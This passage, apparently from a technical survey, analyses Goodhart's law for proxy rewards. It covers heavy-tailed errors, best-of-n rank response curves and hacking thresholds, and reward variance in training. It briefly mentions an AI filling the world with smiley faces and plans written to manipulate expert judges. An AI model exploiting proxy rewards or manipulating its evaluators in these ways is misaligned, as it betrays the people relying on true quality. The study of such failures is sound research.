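El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law concerns the decline in true utility from its peak back to the average. They assume that true utility U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum, where β is greater than 3. They prove that the proxy Û and U are then negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates.

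The reason lies in a property of power laws. If a power-law error is at least x, its expected value is not x plus a constant but x multiplied by (β − 1)/(β − 2), so the larger the error has to be, the further it overshoots. A candidate with true utility u needs an error of at least t − u to clear a high cut-off t. If it does, its expected score is

t + (t − u)/(β − 2),

which is lower for candidates with higher U. For example, with β = 5 and a cut-off of 4, worthless candidates that clear it score 5.33 on average and perfect ones score 5.00. Picking the highest scorers within this group means picking slightly worse candidates.

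A high overall correlation does not prevent this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang shrink the errors so that the correlation over all candidates approaches 1. They set the cut-off so that the fraction of candidates kept is about equal to the ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of U. When β is close to 4, the correlation among the candidates above the cut-off tends to about −1/2.

From this they derive a rule of thumb for how selective to be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to power-law errors. If U and e are both normal, a correlation of 0.9 allows any degree of selection, and the best-of-n winner averages 90% of the possible gain for any n.

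If U is unbounded, its tail matters as much as the error's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider the case where U and the error both follow power laws. If U has the heavier tail, the correlation between Û and U at the top tends to 1, so the proxy works very well where selection is strongest. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative. An investor searching for the rare company that grows a thousandfold may be in the first situation, because real successes of that size exist and could outnumber the companies that only appear that promising because of error. In many other tasks, true utility is bounded because an answer can't be better than correct, so only the error can be extreme.

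### Three limits for bounded utility

Gui and colleagues study the case where U has such a ceiling. They assume that U lies between a lowest and a highest value, that candidates arbitrarily close to the highest value exist, and that e is independent of U. As n grows, the expected utility of best-of-n approaches the highest value if errors are normal, a plateau between the average and the highest value if they are Laplace, and the average of a random draw if they are heavy-tailed.

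The quantity that separates the three is the hazard slope of the error. If p(t) is the density of errors of size t, the hazard slope is

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t),

the rate at which errors become rarer as they grow. Suppose a candidate has an extreme score s. If we credit it with one more unit of true utility, we need one unit less of error to account for the score, and the explanation becomes more likely by a factor of about e^ψ(s). The hazard slope thus measures how strongly an extreme score favours high utility over a large error.

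For the three error distributions in the table of good and bad candidates, the slopes are the same at 1 and then diverge:

| Error | Slope at 1 | Slope at 10 | Slope at 100 | Expected U at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | The best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A plateau |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | The average of a random draw |

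When the slope grows without limit, only the highest utility remains credible as the score rises. When the slope stays constant, each level of utility keeps a fixed advantage over the levels below it. When the slope falls to zero, a score of 1,000 is about equally likely from any candidate, so it can't be used to tell which kind produced it.

The limit has an exact formula. If the hazard slope tends to λ, the expected utility of the highest-scoring candidates tends to

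E[U·e^(λU)] / E[e^(λU)],

which is the average of U after giving each candidate a weight of e^(λU). With λ = 0 all weights are equal, and the result is the ordinary average. As λ grows, the best candidates receive nearly all the weight, and the result approaches the maximum.

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a plateau of 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found this plateau for exponential errors, where λ is 1 divided by the average error. With an average error of 0.1, the plateau is 0.90, and selection reaches it at the top 10% of candidates. With an average error of 1, it is 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 average of a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as the weak form of Goodhart's law, because harder selection neither helps nor hurts after the plateau is reached.

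If a proxy's errors are exponential, a designer can therefore raise the plateau by making the proxy more accurate. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extra accuracy of the same kind delays the decline but doesn't change where it ends, because the limit of the hazard slope is still zero after every error is halved. Gui and colleagues write that the tail determines whether hacking is possible, while correlation determines where it appears.

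### Before the limit

The limit doesn't determine whether expected utility ever falls as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that a higher score never means a lower expected utility if the hazard slope never decreases as errors grow from large negative values to large positive ones. Statisticians call such a density log-concave. Normal and Laplace errors are both log-concave, so with either of them a larger n never hurts. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, if the slope decreases anywhere, there are two levels of utility for which some higher score means a lower expected utility. This happens where a small increase in error reduces the density by a smaller proportion at the larger error a bad candidate needs than at the smaller error a good candidate needs.

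The hazard slope also helps with a puzzle that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. In their numerical calculation, with U evenly spread and log-normal error, expected utility rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warned that the computation might be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because the hazard slope of a log-normal density tends to zero and expected utility must return to the average. For the error distribution they used, the slope increases until the error reaches about 2.6, then decreases. That pattern suggests one rise followed by one long decline, so the early dip may well have been a numerical artefact.

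How soon this matters depends on how fast best-of-n approaches its limit, which differs greatly among the three kinds of error. With exponential tails, best-of-n approaches its plateau quickly, and the remaining gap shrinks by a constant factor with each extra draw. With normal errors, it approaches the top very slowly. If U is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the shortfall from a perfect candidate is roughly 0.13 at a thousand draws and still about 0.10 at a million. More draws keep improving the result, but the improvement soon becomes too small to justify the extra computing.

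Under Student's t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage of best-of-n over a random draw eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Errors with ν = 30 are still heavy-tailed, so the advantage must shrink to zero as n grows, but a test with 512 candidates would show a curve much like the one for normal errors. The same is true of an error that is normal except for one heavy-tailed draw in a million. The rare component alone determines the limit, but with a hundred candidates per prompt it appears in only about one prompt in ten thousand.

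## The view that ranking near the top decides

A system that draws sixteen candidates per prompt is far from unlimited selection. Its designers want to know whether picking the highest-scoring of the sixteen helps, and what would happen after a billion draws may have no bearing on that. Some researchers therefore think we can say whether a proxy is safe to maximise only for a given pool of candidates and a given selection pressure.

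Wahi argues similarly that the damage depends on which outputs a system can reach, which of those outputs the proxy misjudges, and how much the system can search. This view can be stated exactly for best-of-n, because a single curve determines the result at every n.

### Expected utility from ranks

The rank response curve, Q(u), is the average true utility of the outputs at quantile u of the proxy ranking, where u = 1 is the highest score. If the proxy Û ranked every output correctly, Q would never fall as u rises.

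Under best-of-n the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, because any of the n draws can win and the other n − 1 must then all land below it. Expected true utility under best-of-n, written V(n), is the average of Q under that density:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, but it also works with ties if each tied output is assigned its group's average utility. It doesn't assume that the error is independent of U or follows any particular distribution. In Wahi's five-output example, Q is a step function, and a step from quantile a to quantile b has weight b^n − a^n. The weight of C's step, 0.96^n − 0.80^n, is the chance of returning C.

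The formula depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score, or stretching the top of the scale a thousandfold, leaves each output at the same quantile, so V(n) doesn't change. A designer could turn a heavy-tailed set of scores into an evenly spread one without changing any choice. The distribution of scores alone therefore doesn't show whether selection helps. This is consistent with the previous section's result about normal, exponential and heavy-tailed errors, because those errors determine how good and bad candidates mix at each rank. That result gives the limit of Q as u approaches 1.

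Gui and colleagues also give a version that needs no model of the errors. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the odds that an answer with a given score is right are the overall odds, multiplied by the probability that a right answer gets that score and divided by the probability that a wrong one does. Suppose 80% of all answers are right, so the overall odds are 4 to 1, but a wrong answer is eight times as likely as a right one to score in the top 1%. The odds in the top 1% are then 1 to 2, so only a third of those answers are right.

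As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) moves towards the top of the ranking. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1), and for large n the winner comes from the top 1/n of outputs about 63% of the time. With 16 draws, about 64% of winners come from the top sixteenth and 96% from the top three-sixteenths, so mistakes in the lower four-fifths of the ranking hardly matter.

### A defect in the top one per cent

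Let Q(u) = u up to u = 0.99, and Q(u) = 0 above that. The proxy ranks the lower 99% of outputs perfectly, but a sliver of worthless outputs scores higher than all of them. If each output's true utility equals Q at its quantile, the proxy still puts 98% of pairs in the right order. The formula gives

V(n) = n · ∫₀^0.99 u^n du = n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n+1).

| n | Chance that the winner is worthless | V(n) | V(n) without the defect |
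|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.36 | 0.99 |

Expected utility peaks at n = 9 and n = 10, which tie exactly. From n = 69 onwards, selection does worse than a random draw, and V(n) falls to zero as n grows further. One designer could correctly report that this proxy raises quality by two-thirds, and another, using a larger n, that it does more harm than good.

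The answer also depends on the generator. If a better generator produces the worthless outputs only 0.1% of the time, so that Q(u) = u up to 0.999, the best n is 31, with an expected utility of 0.94, and selection stays better than a random draw until n is about 690. Making the defect ten times rarer raises that limit about tenfold but the best n only about threefold. The benefit of another draw shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the expected loss from it is roughly δ, the share of worthless outputs, so the two balance when n is near 1/√δ.

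Selection pressure can also build up without anyone choosing it. Suppose a service returns the best of ten drafts, and a customer's program calls it ten times and keeps the draft that scores highest on the same proxy. That draft is the best of a hundred. With the 1% defect, expected utility falls from 0.81 to 0.36, even though the service and the program each use n = 10.

### Turning points

To find where V(n) turns, we can ask what one more draw adds. It changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner. Gui and colleagues show that

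V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the amount by which Q rises or falls at u. The weight u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the extra draw lifts the winner past quantile u, since the first n draws must all lie below u and the new one above it. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1).

With the 1% defect, a second draw gains 0.167 from the rising part of Q and loses 0.010 at the drop. The tenth draw gains and loses about 0.009, so n = 9 and n = 10 tie. The 65th draw gains 0.0002 and loses 0.0052.

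Gui and colleagues use this identity to show that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more draws never reduce expected utility. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has at most one peak, so a designer can stop at the first n where another draw doesn't help.

The proof is short when Q has a single peak. Raising n by one multiplies the weight at each quantile by u. The rising part of Q lies lower in the ranking than the falling part, so its weight shrinks faster. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so at every larger n. The general proof works like Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes among its coefficients.

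A turn in Q doesn't always produce a turn in V(n). Suppose Q is 0.4 for the lowest tenth of outputs, 0.3 for the next tenth and 1 for the rest. V(n) still rises at every n, because even a second draw gains far more from the step up to 1 than it loses from the dip to 0.3.

These results also hold for an average over many prompts, with Q averaged in the same way, but the best n for the average may not be the best for individual prompts. If half of the prompts have the 1% defect and the other half have a perfect ranking, the best single n is 14. The prompts with the defect would do better with 9 or 10 draws, and the others with as many as the designer can run. Gui and colleagues add that when easy prompts peak early and hard ones late, the averaged Q can have several turning points even if each prompt's curve has only one.

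### Four patterns and a threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, sort the possible results into four patterns. They call the rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and the fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". Simple curves produce all four:

| Pattern | Q(u) | V(1) | V(10) | V(64) | V(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
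| Steady gain | u | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rise then fall | u up to 0.99, then 0 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fall then rise | 1 − u up to 0.99, then 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Immediate decline | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The third proxy ranks excellent outputs at the top but puts ordinary ones in reverse order. A designer who tested it only up to n = 10 would reject it, although it does well at n = 100 and approaches a perfect result beyond that.

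Best-of-n does not always follow one of these four patterns, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it must for any bounded true utility. For example, let Q be 0 up to the median, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 again up to the 99.9th and 1 above that. V(n) then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and climbs towards 1. Their proof fails because it applies a theorem about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The shape result of Gui and colleagues shows that the four patterns are the only possible ones if Q changes direction at most once.

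Khalaf and colleagues also give a quick test for telling the patterns apart, based on whether Q rises or falls at its two ends. The slope at the top determines what happens for large n, but the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to what happens as n first increases from 1, because a single random draw already averages over the whole curve. If Q(u) = 1 + u − 2u², for example, Q rises at the bottom and falls at the top, so the test predicts that V(n) will rise and then fall. But V(n) is 0.83 at n = 1, 0.67 at n = 2 and 0.55 at n = 3, so the designers should not select by this proxy at all.

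Where expected utility does rise and then fall, Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold: the setting beyond which true utility drops while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n it solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

which is the condition that the slope of V(n) is zero when n varies continuously. With the 1% defect the solution is n ≈ 9.49, between the two whole numbers that tie. (Their tuning method, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically.) The fall-then-rise proxy in the table has the same solution, but for that proxy it is the worst n instead of the best. Anyone who solves the equation therefore has to check which kind of turn it has found.

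The tails of the error still matter on this view, because they help determine where Q turns. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n when half of all answers are right and the errors follow a Student's t distribution. The best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22 and 24 with five, and tripling the size of the errors barely changes these values. The size of the errors matters more when they are small compared with the range of U. In simulations with 2.5 degrees of freedom and evenly spread true utility, raising the correlation between Û and U from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. It also reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of U.

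### Defects too rare to see

Suppose two rank response curves agree everywhere except in the top share δ of outputs. The two can give different results only if at least one of the n draws lands in that share, so by Gui and colleagues' bound their expected utilities differ by at most

R · (1 − (1 − δ)^n) ≤ R·n·δ,

where R is the range of U. The difference is negligible while n is far below 1/δ, and can be nearly as large as R when n is far above it.

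Because of this bound, tests on small pools can't guarantee how selection will perform on larger ones. If the top millionth of the perfect curve Q(u) = u is set to zero, V(n) changes by at most 0.0001 for every n up to 100, which no realistic experiment could detect. Yet V(n) then peaks near n = 1,000 and falls to about 0.37 at n = 1,000,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any tested pool size and any level of precision, some other curve matches the results to within that precision but still returns to the average of a random draw at larger n. A curve that rises up to n = 64 is therefore good evidence about performance at n = 64, but it doesn't guarantee good performance at n = 1,000.

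The same bound is somewhat reassuring when n is small. Suppose the proxy badly misjudges one output in 10,000 and ranks the rest well. On a scale from 0 to 1, those misjudgements can lower the expected true utility of best-of-16 by at most 0.0016. The 2ε bound on regret requires a limit on the size of every error, but this one requires only a limit on how often bad errors occur.

A designer can estimate that frequency by labelling random outputs. If 3,000 of them contain no serious misjudgement, the true frequency is below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. The loss is then at most about 0.016 at n = 16, but it could be as high as 0.63 at n = 1,000.

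Someone who expects fixed proxies to do harm eventually can accept all of this and still reply that selection pressure increases over time. Computing gets cheaper, developers raise n, and programs add more rounds of selection. The reply has some force, since a test at n = 16 no longer applies when the system moves to n = 1,000. But it is a prediction about how people will use the proxy, and they can repeat the test before they raise n.

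### Perfect ranking and slow training

A reward model that ranks every output correctly is the best possible scorer for best-of-n, because it picks the truly best candidate the generator supplies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, where a perfectly accurate reward model can be a much worse training signal than one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly.

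Training depends on the gaps between scores as well as on their order. In policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, the optimiser raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average and lowers the probability of those below it. The further a score is from the average, the stronger the push. Suppose a model produces two answers equally often and has one adjustable number for each. If the answers score 0 and 1, the push on each number has size 0.25. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, it has size 0.0025. Best-of-n picks the same answer in both cases, but training starts a hundred times more slowly in the second.

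Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of Û over the outputs the current model tends to produce. They prove that the time needed to raise expected utility by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the initial variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times as long.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not fix this, because most of a reward model's range can cover outputs that the language model almost never produces, while the common ones get nearly equal scores. A designer could stretch the scale between the common scores without changing the ranking, but doing so can change which policy comes out best because training maximises an average score, as in the earlier example of gambles.

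Razin and colleagues construct an inaccurate but effective teacher by giving one good output a far higher score than all others and ranking the rest in reverse. With 1,000 outputs, the teacher's pairwise accuracy is at most 0.2%, similar to that of the reversed list with the best candidate first. Training still moves probability quickly to the good output, provided the initial model already produces it reasonably often. The proof simplifies training by assuming exact gradients, tiny steps and a separate adjustable number for every output.

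Razin and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of U. They trained five weaker reward models as proxies and made a sixth by compressing the strong model's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on the same overall scale before comparing variances.

| Training signal | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Reward variance |
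|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the model's own outputs | 66% | 0.630 |
| Proxy trained only on other models' outputs | 59% | 0.314 |
| U with its scores squeezed together | 100% | 0.111 |
| U itself | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the squeezed scores raised U significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised U more than training on U directly. Across the proxies, the gain in U after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. The exact figures mean little because there were so few proxies, and one was built to be accurate but slow.

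The advantage of an inaccurate proxy is also temporary. In longer training runs, U levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. Training with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of U with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. So the result is about speed in short training runs, which developers often use, and doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

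Razin and colleagues also prove that the better of two reward models can become the worse one when the starting policy changes, because a reward model that separates the common outputs of one language model may give nearly equal scores to those of another. In their experiments with four public reward models, the one that produced the highest U varied between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise U the most. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without considering which language model they will train can't capture this dependence on the language model.

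### Where the labels come from

The obvious objection to this view is that Q is an average of true utility, which the designers can't compute. If they could label every candidate correctly, they would select by the labels instead of a proxy.

They also can't get around this by studying the scores. All four proxies in the table of patterns can have the same distribution of scores, so however much unlabelled data they collected, they couldn't distinguish the proxy that steadily helps from the one that does harm immediately. Methods that use only scores have to add an assumption about how scores relate to true utility.

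But measuring Q takes far fewer labels than replacing the proxy would. A system may answer millions of prompts, while a calibration needs labels only for a sample of them. Khalaf and colleagues propose calibrating once, using an AI judge or a reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. For code and mathematics, a more thorough set of tests or a known answer can provide the labels. Designers who want to check only one value of n can label just the winners. With utilities between 0 and 1, the average over 400 winners has a standard error of at most 0.025.

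A fully labelled pool gives more. From K labelled answers to a prompt, it is possible to compute the expected utility of best-of-n for every n up to K without drawing again. Count the ranks from the lowest score. If we pick n of the K answers at random, the answer at rank j wins with probability

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top answer wins with probability n/K. At n = K it always wins, so the estimate there depends on one label per prompt, and an error in that label counts in full.

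That makes label quality matter most near the top. The judge that supplies the labels is itself a proxy, and if it favors the same confident tone or tidy formatting as the proxy being calibrated, the measured Q will keep rising where the real one falls. The calibration then measures agreement between two scorers. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the proxy's is more useful here than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

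Even with good labels, the full curve may not predict failures better than a simpler measure. Gui and colleagues found that, on real candidate pools, ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted failures about as well as the average of Q near the top. But pairwise accuracy also needs labels, and it doesn't show at which n a failure will appear.

Labels are hardest to get for tasks where even experts can't recognise a good answer, such as the alignment research plans that worried Thomas and Kwa. Nobody can plot Q for those plans today, so designers who select among them have to make assumptions about how the judges' errors arise, including whether judges are more likely to overrate bad plans than good ones.

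## Whether proxy error can be treated as independent of true utility

When nobody can label the top candidates, any forecast of what selection will do depends on an assumption about how the proxy's errors arise. People who think extreme errors determine the outcome usually assume that the error e is independent of true utility U. Under that assumption, selection cannot do worse on average than a random draw. Many people who expect fixed proxies to do harm reject the assumption.

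### Any two functions differ by an "error"

Critics on the alignment forums point out that Û = U + e holds for any two functions, since e is just their difference, so the equation doesn't imply that the error behaves like noise. For example, if a proxy is unrelated to U, and the scores and true utilities each have variance 1, the error has a correlation of −0.71 with U because it is defined as Û − U. The error also tends to be high when Û is high.

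The critics also explain proxy failure differently. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks U in ordinary situations, but elsewhere the two may be unrelated or even opposed, so the error doesn't look like a random number added to each score. For example, smiles stop being a sign of happiness once an AI fills the world with smiley faces, and an expert who judges ordinary research plans well may still be fooled by a plan written to manipulate experts.

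Defenders reply that the error often has a natural meaning. A reward model trained to match U may lack a term that matters only outside the training data, or it may contain an extra one, such as credit for tricking the overseer. It agrees with U on the training data because the two functions share features. Earlier work had already shown that optimising one objective can damage another, so the defenders chose the independent case to find out whether selection could fail even when the objectives don't conflict.

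Their reply works better for extra terms than for missing ones, because an extra term can be independent of U but a missing term usually can't. For example, if U = x + y and Û = x, the missing y is part of U. This dependence is harmless if x and y are unrelated, since picking the highest x leaves y at its average and U rises one for one with the score. It becomes a problem when more x means less y, as under the resource limits in Neth's example.

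It isn't enough to assume only that errors average zero and have light tails at every level of U, though some of the defenders hoped a weaker assumption like this would do. In a counterexample raised in the same discussions, U is standard normal. If every candidate has an independent normal error with variance 4, expected utility is a fifth of the score and grows without limit. Removing the error from every candidate whose U is above 1 or below −1 makes the proxy more accurate, but expected utility at a score of 10 drops from 2 to about 0.56, and its limit is no higher than 1. Errors no longer raise the scores of excellent candidates, so nearly all the very high scores belong to middling candidates with large errors.

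### Which failures noise can represent

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Modelling proxy error as independent noise fully represents only the regressional mechanism.

Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for anything besides true utility that raises the score. The additive model, in which the score is true utility U plus error e, describes this failure. If U and e are normal and equally variable, half of a high score is error on average.

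In an extremal failure, selection moves into a region where the old relation between Û and U no longer holds. Suppose U = x − x²/20, and the designers have only seen values of x up to 2. In that range, the proxy Û = x is off by at most 0.2. But a system that maximizes Û will raise x to 20 if it can, which gives U = 0, while x = 10 would have given U = 5. The proxy fails in this case because the designers' model was too simple. A proxy can also fail because the process itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. Independent noise can model a region where scores have large errors regardless of quality, but not an error that grows steadily as candidates get worse.

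Causal failure comes from acting on the world instead of choosing among things already in it. A teacher who changes a grade from 55 to 90 hasn't taught the student anything. The grade may have been an excellent proxy until then, so a study of unaltered grades would have missed the error the change introduced. In Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example, failure can occur even when the builder's model of wind speeds is correct, because putting many windmills in one area slows the wind. Treating proxy error as noise drawn from a fixed distribution misses this kind of failure, because the error depends on what the designers do.

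Adversarial failure needs a second agent with other aims. The usual illustration is the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant also give a model in which the agent exploits noise that starts out independent. In a small version of it, U is 1 or −1 and the error is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally common:

| U | e | Û | After the rival's screening |
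|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | removed |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | stays |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | stays |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | removed |

A designer who sees the full list picks the candidate with a score of 3, which is good. A rival who wants a bad result removes every candidate whose true utility U and proxy error e have the same sign, without changing any scores. The designer then picks the candidate with a score of 1, which is bad.

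Manheim and Garrabrant note that adversaries work through the other three mechanisms. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) therefore treats adversarial behaviour as a way of exploiting those mechanisms rather than as a fourth mechanism.

### Normal errors that vary with utility

The mildest way to drop independence is to let U and e follow a joint normal distribution with any covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out this case. With both averages at zero, the expected utility of a candidate with score s is

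s · (Var(U) + Cov(U, e)) / (Var(U) + Var(e) + 2Cov(U, e)).

The denominator, Var(Û), is positive, so the sign depends on the numerator, which is the covariance of U and Û. Expected utility therefore rises with the score exactly when the proxy and true utility are positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for the case where U varies more than the error. This condition is sufficient, because the covariance of U and the error then can't be negative enough to cancel Var(U), but it isn't necessary.

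In the table, Var(U) is 1. The last column is the average utility of the best-of-100 winner, which equals 2.51 times the correlation between Û and U.

| Var(e) | Cov(U, e) | Expected U per unit of score | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.89 |

In the top row, the winner is worth more than its score because the proxy consistently undervalues good candidates. This is the reverse of the optimizer's curse. In the bottom row, selection does harm from the second draw onwards. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that a negative covariance raises the expected utility at a given score. This is right under their assumption that U varies more than the error, but the rows with an error variance of 4 show the opposite.

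For the proxy that omits y, the numerator is Var(x) + Cov(x, y), so selecting for x does harm only if y falls by more than one unit, on average, for each unit that x rises.

Dependence is easy to handle when U and Û are jointly normal, because the same linear relation holds between them everywhere. A designer could measure the correlation on ordinary candidates and know what happens at the extremes. The normal case doesn't resolve the critics' objection, though, because they argue that the relation changes at the extremes.

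### When poor candidates have the largest errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example is much less benign. U follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it is never below 0. Given U, the chance that the error exceeds x is

P(e > x | U) = exp(−U · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Take η = 1 and b = 3. A candidate of average quality, with U = 1, has an error above 3 about once in 3,000 times. A nearly worthless one, with U = 0.01, has such an error 92% of the time.

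Averaged over all candidates, the chance of an error above x follows a power law, (η/x)^(b−1). U has a much thinner tail, so almost every extreme score comes from an enormous error, and enormous errors occur in candidates with almost no utility. As the cut-off rises, expected utility falls to 0, the minimum possible, while a random draw has an expected utility of 1. If error were independent of utility, selecting for high scores could not push expected utility below that of a random draw.

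Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that utility falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This happens because, in this model, the average utility of candidates with an error above x equals the probability of an error above x. A lighter tail makes an error of a given size rarer, so only candidates with lower utility can produce it. At a cut-off of 100, the average utility of the remaining candidates is about one ten-thousandth with b = 3 and one hundred-millionth with the lighter tail, b = 5.

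But the comparison fixes the score and lets the selection pressure vary. With b = 5, only one candidate in a hundred million scores above 100. To be equally selective with b = 3, a designer would need a cut-off of 10,000, and the average utility would again be about one hundred-millionth. Changing b stretches or squeezes the errors without changing their order, so once errors dominate the scores, the same candidates are selected. A lighter tail even delays the decline as n grows, because U then has more influence on moderately high scores. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors.

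Harm does not require heavy tails either. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors that average zero but have a different variance at each level of U. They prove that, as the score rises, expected utility approaches the level of U with the largest variance. A normal error with standard deviation σ produces a very high score s with a likelihood of roughly exp(−s²/2σ²). Higher true utility changes the exponent only in proportion to s, while a larger σ changes it in proportion to s², so the effect of σ dominates at high enough scores.

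Suppose half the candidates are good (U = 1), with proxy errors of standard deviation 1, and half are bad (U = 0), with proxy errors of standard deviation 2. A candidate that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being good. The chance falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5. Best-of-n therefore returns a good candidate 59% of the time at n = 3, about half the time at n = 8, 40% at n = 16 and 11% at n = 100. Dependence between error and utility can also improve selection. If the two standard deviations were swapped, best-of-n with a large n would return a good candidate almost every time.

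Gui and colleagues also simulated this with up to 512 candidates. In all six settings where the variance rose with U, the result was best at 512. In four of the six settings where the variance fell with U, adding candidates eventually made the result worse, and in the setting with the largest drop, selection did worse than a random draw. One of the proxies in those four settings ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

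Checking that the errors have the same average and variance at every level of U would not be enough to show that they are independent of U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which both are the same at every level, but the errors have a thicker tail at some levels than at others. Harder selection then favours whichever level has the thickest tail. If the tail is thickest for infinitely bad candidates, expected utility falls without limit.

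These examples are constructed, and the dependence in them was chosen to make the mathematics tractable or the outcome dramatic. They show that the safety of light-tailed errors depended on independence as much as on the tails, but not that real proxies make their largest errors on poor candidates. Real proxies might plausibly do so, because a judge has little room to overrate a correct proof but can overrate a wrong one by a lot if they miss the mistake.

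### An error that new data can't remove

If errors were random noise, a designer could detect them with fresh data. One method, sample splitting, uses half of the data to choose a candidate and the other half to estimate its value, because the lucky errors in one half wouldn't recur in the other. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how this method can fail when the model has the wrong functional form.

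In their construction, an option is a number t between 0 and 1. True utility U rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data on options spread evenly over the range, and fits a straight line through the origin. With t₀ = 0.99 and a maximum utility of 1, the fitted line is Û = 0.995t. The fit is excellent, with a mean squared error of about 0.003 and a correlation of 0.98 with U. The line is highest at t = 1, where predicted utility is 0.995 but true utility is 0. A randomly chosen option would have a utility of 0.5 on average.

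Sample splitting does not remove the error, because fitting the second half of the data gives the same line. The error is a fixed property of the option at t = 1, so every refit reproduces it. Trying that option once would reveal the error. Moderate selection would still have worked, since the best of 10 random options by this proxy has an average utility of 0.87, compared with about 0.10 for the best of 1,000.

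The construction also gives an example of error that depends on true utility. At every level of U, about 1% of the options lie beyond the peak, and all of them score close to 1, so the line overestimates the worse ones by more.

Using a more flexible model doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second construction by Bastani and colleagues, the model family includes the truth, but regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted model simple, still causes bias. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The standard evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate decisions, still showed gains of around 60%. Of 55 *Management Science* papers they reviewed, 53 used this method, though that doesn't mean the gains in all 53 were illusory.

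### The true and spurious parts of a reward

A more direct way to ask whether dependence matters is to split the proxy into a part that tracks quality and a part that doesn't. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward as

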